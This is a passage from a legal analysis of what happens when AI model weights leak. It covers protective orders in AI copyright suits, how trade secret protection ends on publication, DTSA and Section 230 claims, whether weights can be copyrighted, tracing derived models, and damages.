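Read literally, the authors' order would free everyone from its restrictions after the same leak. A firm could move its copy to an ordinary networked computer or give it to an expert who had failed the vetting. Plaintiffs who had won only supervised tests could download the leaked file, check its hash to confirm it was the right one, and test it however they liked. A judge would probably refuse to let the leaker's own firm rely on that reading, and could still punish the expert who posted the file, because the order protected it at the time. The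 other firms did nothing wrong and would have a stronger argument for the literal reading.

The model order also has a gap, because it preserves protection only if someone violated that order. If one of the developer's own engineers leaked the checkpoint, protection would end in California as well. If hackers took it from a law firm, protection might depend on how the firm had stored it. A firm that left an unencrypted drive in an unlocked office probably violated its duty to store the material securely, so the remaining copies would stay protected. If the firm had taken every reasonable precaution, the copies would probably lose protection. To keep the order in force after such a theft, the developer would have to prove that its opponent had been careless.

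The newspapers' cases and *Bartz* add little certainty. The March 2025 stipulation in the newspapers' cases, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, has no public-domain clause of its own. It adopts an earlier order from the *Daily News* case, whose wording would decide the matter. The *Joint Stipulation* on inspecting Anthropic's data in *Bartz* defers to a November 2024 protective order, which probably follows the California model. Anthropic's *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order* (2025), filed in the music publishers' suit, describes the order there as based on that model and says *Bartz* had "the same protective order language". However, that passage is about the limit on using confidential material, not the public-domain clause.

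The order's limit on use is another reason its wording matters. Anthropic accused the music publishers' lawyers of treating its confidential documents as a reference library for future lawsuits. By Anthropic's account, the publishers answered that they had always obeyed the order and that the company was trying to make itself immune from suit. If a leak took a checkpoint out of the order, the limit would no longer apply, and the lawyers could use the file to build their next case. Anthropic also cited a 2017 decision in a suit against Uber, in which the judge advised lawyers who doubted an order's scope to ask the court first, advice that also applies to a firm holding a leaked checkpoint.

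A protective order for weights could avoid most of these problems by keeping the file protected after any publication the developer did not authorize, unless the judge decides otherwise.

### What publication does to a trade secret

A protective order binds only a limited group of people, so against strangers the developer has to rely mainly on trade secret law, which protects only secret information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to owning a trade secret, and that if the owner publishes the secret or gives it to people who have no duty to protect it, "his property right is extinguished". It is harder to say whether disclosure by a thief also ends that right.

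In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), Judge Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, found that a trade secret posted online is "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve". Arnaldo Lerma, a former Scientologist, had posted some of the church's secret teachings on the internet, where they stayed for about ten days. Brinkema thought that the person who first posted a trade secret might be liable, but that someone who merely downloaded it was not. The church later won a copyright claim against Lerma, but only $2,500 in damages.

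The leading California case arose after a Norwegian teenager posted DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program at issue in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in October 1999. Andrew Bunner put a copy on his website, and the association that licensed the encryption sued him and others for spreading its trade secrets. It won a preliminary injunction, which an appeals court reversed on free speech grounds. The California Supreme Court's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) again allowed for an injunction against someone who posts secrets with reason to know that another person obtained them improperly. Justice Moreno agreed that the First Amendment does not always forbid such injunctions, but he wanted appeals courts to review them without the usual deference and would have ended this case immediately.

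The state Supreme Court had assumed that the trade secret claim was sound and sent the case back for a check of the evidence. The California Court of Appeal (2004) then rejected the claim because the association had not shown that the information was still secret when Bunner posted it. Dozens of sites had posted the program or linked to it before the association sued. LexPlug's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner*, a summary for law students, adds that the plaintiff must also show interim harm from that defendant's disclosure. A developer would find that hard to show against someone who shared a checkpoint after thousands of others had.

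The hacker magazine in *Corley* lost because the studios relied on a federal law against tools that defeat copy protection, and that law applies whether or not the information is secret. Copyright matters because a developer whose checkpoint has leaked would also want a claim that does not depend on secrecy.

Under *Lerma* and *Bunner*, a thief can destroy valuable property by posting it. The opposite rule would forbid people to use information that anyone can find and make them guess which public files were once someone's secret. Most courts compromise by holding the original wrongdoer liable and leaving later recipients alone once the information is generally known.

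### Short and obscure postings

The appeals court in *Bunner* said a trade secret may survive a posting too obscure or brief for competitors and others who could profit from the information to notice. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the main federal statute, likewise requires that the information draw its value from the fact that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it by proper means.

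A leaked checkpoint might keep some legal protection, judging by a criminal case over leaked Microsoft software. After parts of the Windows source code appeared online in February 2004, William Genovese offered copies for sale on his website. He argued that the code was no longer secret, but in 2005 a federal judge in New York let the prosecution continue, reasoning that an illicit release does not end protection unless the information becomes generally known. Genovese's own advertisement suggested that copies were still scarce enough to sell. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison.

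A checkpoint's size helps the developer if the posting is brief. If a host removed a two-terabyte file after an hour, someone downloading it at one gigabit per second would have 450 gigabytes, which is less than a quarter of the file and nearly useless without the rest. The developer should ask the host to preserve its download records, because they could show that nobody finished. On a torrent network, the developer should record how many people are sharing a complete copy, because whether the checkpoint keeps any legal protection will probably depend on that number.

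If a few hundred hobbyists have complete copies, it is less clear whether the checkpoint keeps any legal protection. The developer could argue that the file keeps its commercial value because competitors have avoided it on their lawyers' advice. A defendant would answer that those competitors could get it whenever they wanted. The developer's argument is reasonable in the first days but weakens quickly, particularly once people start publishing improved versions.

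### What may stay secret

A developer may still have trade secrets in how it trained a model after the weights leak. A checkpoint reveals the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers, but not the training code, data mixture or failed experiments. Courts have treated ordinary software similarly. In *Barr-Mullin v. Browning* (1993), a North Carolina appeals court held that source code could remain a trade secret even though the company sold customers the compiled program, which computers run but people can hardly read. The developer could therefore still sue an engineer who took its training recipe to a rival after the leak.

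The weights themselves are harder to protect than the method used to produce them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing the method, so keeping the method secret does not protect them. The developer has a better argument if only a compressed version has leaked, because the full-precision file contains detail that nobody outside the company has. That detail could have commercial value if it improves further training, but a judge would want evidence of a real difference in performance. Later checkpoints trained from the leaked one remain secret, although they may be worth less once the public has their starting point.

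### Claims against the leaker and the users

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) lets a trade secret's owner sue anyone who acquires, uses or discloses the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that another person obtained it by improper means. Improper means include breaching a duty of secrecy, so an expert who posted a checkpoint in violation of a protective order would have used improper means. A judge can order compensation for the owner's losses and any further gains the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the defendant acted willfully and maliciously, the judge can add up to twice that amount. The Act gives people immunity from trade secret claims when they confidentially report a suspected crime to the government or a lawyer, but that immunity might not protect an expert from contempt.

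A downloader's liability depends on when they took the file as well as what they knew. Someone who took it in the first hour, from a post boasting that it was stolen, probably acquired a trade secret by improper means, but someone who took it a month later, when thousands of people had it, probably did not, even after reading the same post. Under California's trade secret statute, a judge can extend an injunction for a reasonable time after the secret is gone to remove any commercial advantage the defendant gained from taking it. A company that began building a product on the stolen checkpoint during the first week could still face an order, even though its competitors might now use the file freely.

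The DTSA also covers some conduct outside the United States, if the offender is American or commits an act there that furthers the theft. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit applied it to a Chinese company's worldwide sales of radios built with Motorola's stolen source code, and upheld $407.4 million in damages under the Act. But Hytera, unlike an anonymous downloader, was a known company with sales in the United States.

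Trade secret claims mostly won't work against websites that host the file. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, but not from claims under intellectual property laws. Congress provided that the DTSA does not count as an intellectual property law under other federal statutes, and a Massachusetts federal court relied on this in 2018 to dismiss a trade secret claim against the employer-review site Glassdoor. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal laws, so Section 230 also blocks most state trade secret claims there. A host may remove a stolen model voluntarily, but the developer would struggle to force its removal.

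A contract can outlast the secret it covers. In a 1959 case over the Listerine formula, a federal judge in New York held that the manufacturer had to keep paying for the formula, as it had promised in the 1880s, even though the formula had become public. A developer could similarly require each expert to promise directly that the duty to protect a checkpoint will survive a leak. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so the developer could not enforce it against strangers sharing the file.

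### Copyright in weights

Copyright does not depend on secrecy, so a leak would not end it. Copyright would also give the developer a simple way to press hosts to remove the file. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host that wants protection from damages must promptly remove a file when the copyright owner sends a proper notice. If the uploader objects, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Before suing over an American work, the owner must apply to register the copyright and wait for the Copyright Office to decide. A host that doubted the claim could therefore wait to see whether the developer was willing to go to court.

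A defendant could argue that model weights lack the authorship copyright requires. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court denied protection to an alphabetical telephone directory because it lacked creativity, however much work had gone into it. By that reasoning, the cost of training a model is irrelevant. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a work needs a human author. Engineers set up the training process, but an algorithm, not a person, chooses the value of each of the billions of weights. The defendant could also argue that weights are the working parts of a method of operation, which the Copyright Act does not protect.

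Developers can argue that copyright protects weights as it protects compiled software. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), the Third Circuit held that copyright protects programs in a form that only machines read. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as instructions used "directly or indirectly in a computer" to bring about a result, and weights arguably do that indirectly. Engineers also make many creative choices, including which data to use and which example conversations to write for training. A photographer similarly makes creative choices but leaves the camera to record the image.

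Weights differ from compiled software because a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, and nobody writes an earlier version of the weights. A photograph is a better comparison, but a photographer's choices are visible in the picture, whereas nobody can point to the developer's choices in a list of numbers. A developer that argued that its selection of books survives in the weights would also help the novelists suing it. If it had used the books unlawfully, the Copyright Act would deny protection to any part of a derivative work that used them.

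The Copyright Office does not appear to have decided whether model weights qualify for registration. In a January 2025 report on works made with AI, it said that copyright requires human authorship but can protect human contributions such as creative selection and arrangement. Its longstanding rules also exclude works that a machine produces automatically without creative human input. These positions suggest that an application to register weights alone would probably fail, though the developer could challenge a refusal in court.

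Authors whose works a model has memorized may have a stronger copyright claim over a leaked checkpoint than the company that trained it. In a May 2025 report on training, the Copyright Office found a strong argument that copying a model's weights also copies any protected works it has memorized. If a leaked checkpoint could reproduce most of a novel, the novelist might be able to send a takedown notice even if the developer could not.

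### Models built from the leaked one

People who get a leaked checkpoint usually train it further, but the weights stay close enough to the original to show the copying. One common measure of similarity is 1 for identical sets of weights and about 0 for unrelated ones. If further training adds a random change one tenth the size of the original weights, the similarity is still about 0.995, and if the change is as large as the original weights, it is about 0.71. Blending the model with another lowers the similarity, but it would still be far from what chance would produce.

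The comparison needs both sets of weights. If the new model is free to download, the developer can make the comparison alone. If a rival sells access through an interface, the developer has to sue and ask for the rival's weights, and the rival can raise every objection the developer once raised against the novelists. A neutral expert who compares both files in a guarded room would suit this case well.

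To win, the checkpoint's owner must prove both that the rival copied it and that it was still secret at the time. In *Mangren Research v. National Chemical* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a company can misuse a trade secret even if it changes the formula, as long as its product substantially derives from the secret. A further-trained model would easily meet that test. But under the reasoning in *Bunner*, there would be no misuse if the checkpoint was no longer secret when the training began, however similar the two models are. The rival's training records would therefore matter more than the similarity score, since they would show when it obtained the file.

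Someone could instead use the leaked model to write millions of answers and train a new model to imitate them. Doing this while the original was still secret would probably count as using the secret, but the new model's weights would not reveal it, so the developer would need other evidence, such as emails or the prompts the rival used. One possible trace is a statistical watermark, a pattern in word choice that readers do not notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) describes experiments that detected when a model had been trained on watermarked text. However, developers usually add such watermarks with separate software as the model writes, and a person running a stolen checkpoint could leave that software out. The developer would therefore have to train the watermark into the weights before the leak.

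Courts could restrain a company that built a product this way, and there is some precedent for requiring it to delete the product. *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, notes that the home camera company Ring had to delete face recordings it had used to train algorithms without users' consent, along with the affected work products, unless this was technically infeasible. A judge could draft a similar order for a model trained on a stolen one. The order would work if the company had kept the derived model on its own servers, but if it had already published the model, deletion would remove only one of many copies.

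### What money can repair

Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $300 million in the year before its successor replaces it, and a leak costs it a third of those sales. The loss is $100 million, and experts can dispute that figure as in any trade secret case. If a well-funded rival took the file willfully and maliciously, the judge could award up to $200 million more. The law also prevents some of the loss, because businesses that would pay for a model tend to avoid a stolen one that might get them sued, so the developer could keep most of its customers even if thousands of hobbyists had the checkpoint.

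Deleting most copies does not reduce the danger to the public in the same way. If 10,000 people had a model that could help an attacker break into hospital computers, and courts somehow made 9,900 of them delete it, the other 100 would still have the full capability and could share it again. The damage would depend on the most malicious person holding the file, who is also the least likely to obey a judge. The people the attacker hurt would not be parties to the developer's lawsuit, and any award would go to the developer.
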